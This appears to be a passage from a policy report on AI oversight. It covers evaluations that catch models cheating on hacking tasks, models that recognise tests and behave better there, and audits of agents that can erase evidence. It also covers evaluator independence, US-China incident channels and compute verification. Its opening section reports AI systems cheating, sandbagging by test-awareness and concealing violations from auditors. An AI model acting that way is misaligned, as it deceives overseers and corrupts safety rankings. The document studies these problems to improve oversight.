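How much cheating a test finds depends heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) studied 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of records from the same family of tasks and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Telling the models that cheating meant automatic failure and giving them a list of forbidden behaviour cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning.

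A model that can tell tests from real use can score better than a safer model that can't. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It will cheat in 1% of tests. Another model cheats in 4% of real tasks and never recognises a test, so it will cheat in 4% of tests. The second model looks four times as bad, although it cheats less than half as often in real use. Running more tests would make both scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

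Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this by reading records of real work. One of the claims Apollo will check at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, where they have less reason to suspect a test.

Records help only if the model can't alter them. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) extends the standard economics of inspection to AI agents. Unlike a regulator fining a company, a developer can make the penalty in a model's training as large as it likes. Rare audits could then deter every kind of agent, if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will come. If agents can erase the evidence, larger penalties aren't enough, and the developer has to make cheating less rewarding or concealment harder. Stronger auditing also leaves the remaining violations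 better hidden, so detected cheating can fall either because agents behave better or because they hide more of what they do.

### Evaluators who depend on consent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

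Part of this criticism doesn't fit METR's record. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, questioned the company's threshold in November, and prominently disclosed the redactions. It probably would have done none of these things if it were merely protecting a friend. The objection about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. An evaluator who knows that access is voluntary may soften a finding or avoid a question, and outsiders would never find out.

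Several of the agreements include terms meant to limit this pressure. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the board committee. These terms make interference more visible but don't prevent it. SB 53 doesn't prevent it either, because it requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to give any of them access.

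With a legal right of access, evaluators would no longer need consent, but they would still need reliable methods. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for loss of control, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned in training to pass them. Even on the simpler question of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and still found answers from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible.

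## The record of trust-building between governments

Anthropic gave six people from METR inside access to study its research. Rival governments have never given each other comparable access to an AI developer. They learn about each other's programmes mostly from published models, official statements and spying.

The United States and China would need to trust each other for two purposes. Each government would need confidence that the other isn't secretly racing ahead on AI while it holds back. And if, say, a runaway Chinese AI agent turned up in an American power company's network, the two governments would need to establish quickly that it was an accident. Handling accidents is easier because it requires prompt and honest reports rather than access to secrets, and neither side has to slow its AI development.

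### From statements to inspections

A trust-building measure is good evidence only if honest and cheating governments would respond to it differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington sees a 40% chance that Beijing would hold back if the United States did. An honest government would sign a joint statement 95% of the time and a cheating one 90% of the time, so a signature raises Washington's estimate to only 41%. If an honest government would admit inspectors and pass 80% of the time, and a cheating one 10% of the time, a passed inspection raises the estimate to 84%. In the earlier assurance game, being careful is the better choice only above 50%, so only the inspection would change Washington's decision.

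The table runs from the weakest measure to the strongest.

| Measure | What the other side learns | How a government could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Which dangers the government will admit in public | Sign and change nothing |
| Expert dialogue | How specialists define and rank the risks | Send people who know nothing about secret projects |
| Incident channel | That something happened, and the sender's explanation | Stay silent, or blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent |
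| Joint testing | How one model behaves on agreed tests | Submit a weaker model, or one that recognises tests |
| Declared facilities | Where the known chips are and who runs them | Leave a site off the list |
| Inspections | What is happening at the sites inspectors visit | Do the forbidden work somewhere else |

The stronger measures also carry greater risks. Inspectors may carry away trade secrets, and an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Barnett and Scher describe a possible future in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They rate the risk of war in this future as high, and the stand-off is stable only if each side can see the other's projects clearly. Openness could therefore reassure a rival or help it plan an attack.

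The furthest step the United States and China have taken is to agree on an incident channel. Other governments have gone further through a network of state AI institutes, founded in 2024 without China, which has run joint tests of models. Experts are also ahead of their governments. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes five years of unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI in national security. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, found that cross-border exchange of risk information was among the clearest gaps. But the report left out military AI, where mistrust is probably deepest.

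### Declarations and the first talks

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign its ministerial statement. China signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. None of these texts provides for inspections or penalties, and research on older treaties gives little reason to expect much from agreements without enforcement.

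Official talks between Washington and Beijing began in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly from the start. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, with the Americans sending technical experts and the Chinese sending political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

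That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It addresses a catastrophic danger, but neither country can verify it without seeing the other's nuclear command system, which both would be very reluctant to reveal.

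The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, points out that the United States and China went more than two years without official AI talks. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced an agreement to hold a new dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The leaders signed nothing on AI during that visit, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

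### The incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

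Beijing published nearly the same text the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version calls it AI.

A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They would be comparing methods, which is a smaller step than testing a model together. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks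 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A government can share only what it knows, even through a well-staffed channel. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing for days, and Beijing might have taken the silence for guilt. Better reporting by American companies to their own government would therefore make the international channel more useful, and the United States could arrange it without negotiating with China.

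### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides' accounts of what they agreed differ. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". At the regional summit there the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

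Bessent made the most specific claim the next day on CNBC, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. On its face, the agreement goes well beyond Lima, since it covers all military decisions made with AI, not only the use of nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. "Involve" is also a weak word, since it would cover an officer who spends ten seconds approving each target that a computer selects.

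| Date | What the United States and China agreed | Form of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI could cause catastrophic harm | A declaration that both signed, with 26 other countries and the EU |
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both leaders |
| May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | A Chinese announcement, with nothing signed |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Two similar texts that the governments published separately |
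| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | One American official's spoken account |

Since 2023, the agreements have become more practical but less formal. The recent ones can still be useful, since a telephone line can work without a treaty, but governments can easily drop them, as the Geneva talks showed.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would improve on the Bletchley text if the final version defined them. The compact is still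 only a proposal, and the G20 normally works by consensus. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

### Checking a limit on training

None of these agreements limits AI development, so there are no limits to verify yet. If governments did agree on one, the size of training runs would be easiest to check, because the largest runs need so many chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining several verification methods.

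First, in *chip accounting*, inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to registered data centres. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace, and intelligence agencies and police would have to find them through sales records, compulsory reporting and electricity use.

The limit determines how accurate the chip count must be. If a top-end chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 chips that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored would need about four years to reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A thousand hidden chips, costing about $31 million, could reach the threshold in 23 days and would draw roughly as much power as a small data centre. If the world had 10 million such chips, an inventory that accounted for 99.9% of them would miss 10,000, enough for ten such projects.

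A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 applies, would occupy 100,000 chips for the same 23 days. Those chips would cost about $3 billion and would be very hard to hide from satellites and power companies. A limit near today's frontier is therefore much easier to verify than a strict one, but it gives less protection.

*Data-centre inspection* would show whether the declared chips are present and whether undeclared ones have arrived. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. This is much more intrusive than an annual visit, and a government that trains military models in the same buildings would resist it.

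Checks on computing workloads have to distinguish training a new model from running a finished one. Training a large model usually requires very fast links between thousands of chips, while small groups of chips can answer users' questions, so inspectors could limit large-scale training by restricting those links. But the distinction is weakening because in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of the time generating answers for a program to score, which looks a lot like ordinary use from outside.

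*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for inspectors to check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 chosen at random would expose the fraud about 95% of the time. The method can't detect anything done on chips that inspectors don't know about.

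Intelligence and whistleblowers are the main defence against hidden sites. If a secret project employs 100 people and each has an independent 1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 63%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. AI systems are taking over more of the research, so future secret projects may need fewer people who could reveal them.

### What exists and how long the rest would take

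Governments already have much of the equipment they need to watch from a distance, including satellites, spies and customs records. They also have decades of practice inspecting nuclear sites. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has developed software that can estimate which country a chip is in, but installing it is optional. Methods for proving what a chip has computed are at the research or prototype stage. Scher and colleagues say their coalition would still have to develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chip. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher listed monitoring known computing power among their open research questions. There is no international inspectorate for AI data centres.

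Any estimate of the time needed is rough, because no state has built such a system. Two willing governments could probably put inspectors in their largest data centres within months. Secure monitoring built into the chips would take years, since engineers have to design it, let others try to break it and then manufacture it. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, seven-eighths of capacity would have it after three years. The remaining eighth would be old chips, and a cheat would need only a small fraction of them, so inspectors would have to deal with those chips in person.

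Scher and colleagues expect a joint American and Chinese pause to last only a couple of years. If so, a verification system that took three years to build would be finished too late, unless governments started on it before they agreed to pause. This is a good reason to fund the research now, even for governments that expect never to use it.

### Whether talking reduces risk

The main argument for building trust without a treaty is that it could help governments handle accidents. In a case like RAND's cyberattack scenario, a government with a hotline could ask the other side what happened instead of guessing. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argued for one more than two years before the two governments agreed to create it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the two countries' maritime military talks as a model.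 They find that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* would start with information sharing that requires little of either side and build up to technical cooperation.

This argument is persuasive but limited in scope. If wars starting from misread AI accidents made up 5% of total catastrophic risk (an invented figure) and a good channel between governments halved that danger, total risk would fall by 2.5%. That is a good return on an inexpensive measure, but a sufficient strategy might have to cut risk a hundredfold. The channel would do nothing directly about a model that escapes everyone's control or helps a terrorist make a pathogen.

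Supporters reply that small steps make larger ones possible. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Arab News that there is no substitute for direct dialogue between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". The record gives this view limited support. The Geneva talks led to the Lima statement within six months, but then the channel lapsed and the two countries had to start again.

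Critics of the talks have opposite fears. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, which other nations could exploit to catch up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said much the same about global governance. Others worry that the talks will never lead to limits and will give governments an excuse to avoid them. Before the September meetings, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two countries to seriously discuss the pace of development. The texts the two governments published afterwards mention only risks, benefits and incidents.

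So far, neither Washington nor Beijing has moved towards limits. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Washington even strengthened its ban on Chinese companies around the time of the Shenzhen talks. The mistrust is mutual. Fudan University describes continuing American pressure for tighter chip controls and a White House memorandum accusing actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Published safety results do little to reduce this mistrust. A column in the Jewish World Review cites the research group Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations with any release in the past year.

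It is harder to show that the talks gave governments an excuse to do less, because that requires showing that they would otherwise have done more. The period after May 2024 provides a crude test. The United States and China held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years, and neither accepted a limit on frontier development in that time. Their talks don't seem to have displaced stronger action.

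Britain is a better example of delay. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the Manchester Compact takes two years to negotiate, a British law could wait at least as long. Waiting for international principles makes sense for rules that would put British companies at a disadvantage, but much less sense for incident reporting, which costs little and which the compact would need.

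### Models that anyone can download

Neither better relations between Washington and Beijing nor any agreement could recall copies of AI models that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek-R1, from China, and gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI, each took at least four times as many operations to train as the draft treaty would allow. These two models are now old and probably not dangerous enough to matter much, but an agreement also could not recall copies of any later model whose developer published the weights before the deal.

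A deal between the United States and China could still stop their companies from publishing more model weights. That would cover most of the strongest downloadable models, since the best ones are Chinese. It would not cover the French company Mistral, which released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in late October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). France belongs to the G20, so it would at least take part in negotiating a compact there.

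Downloadable models also make an incident channel less informative. Suppose someone in a third country alters a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital network. Investigators trace the model to its Chinese developer, and Washington asks Beijing for an explanation. Beijing could truthfully answer that it knows nothing about the attack, but a government behind the attack would give the same answer. Neither the developer's records nor an inspection of Chinese data centres could show whether the answer was true.
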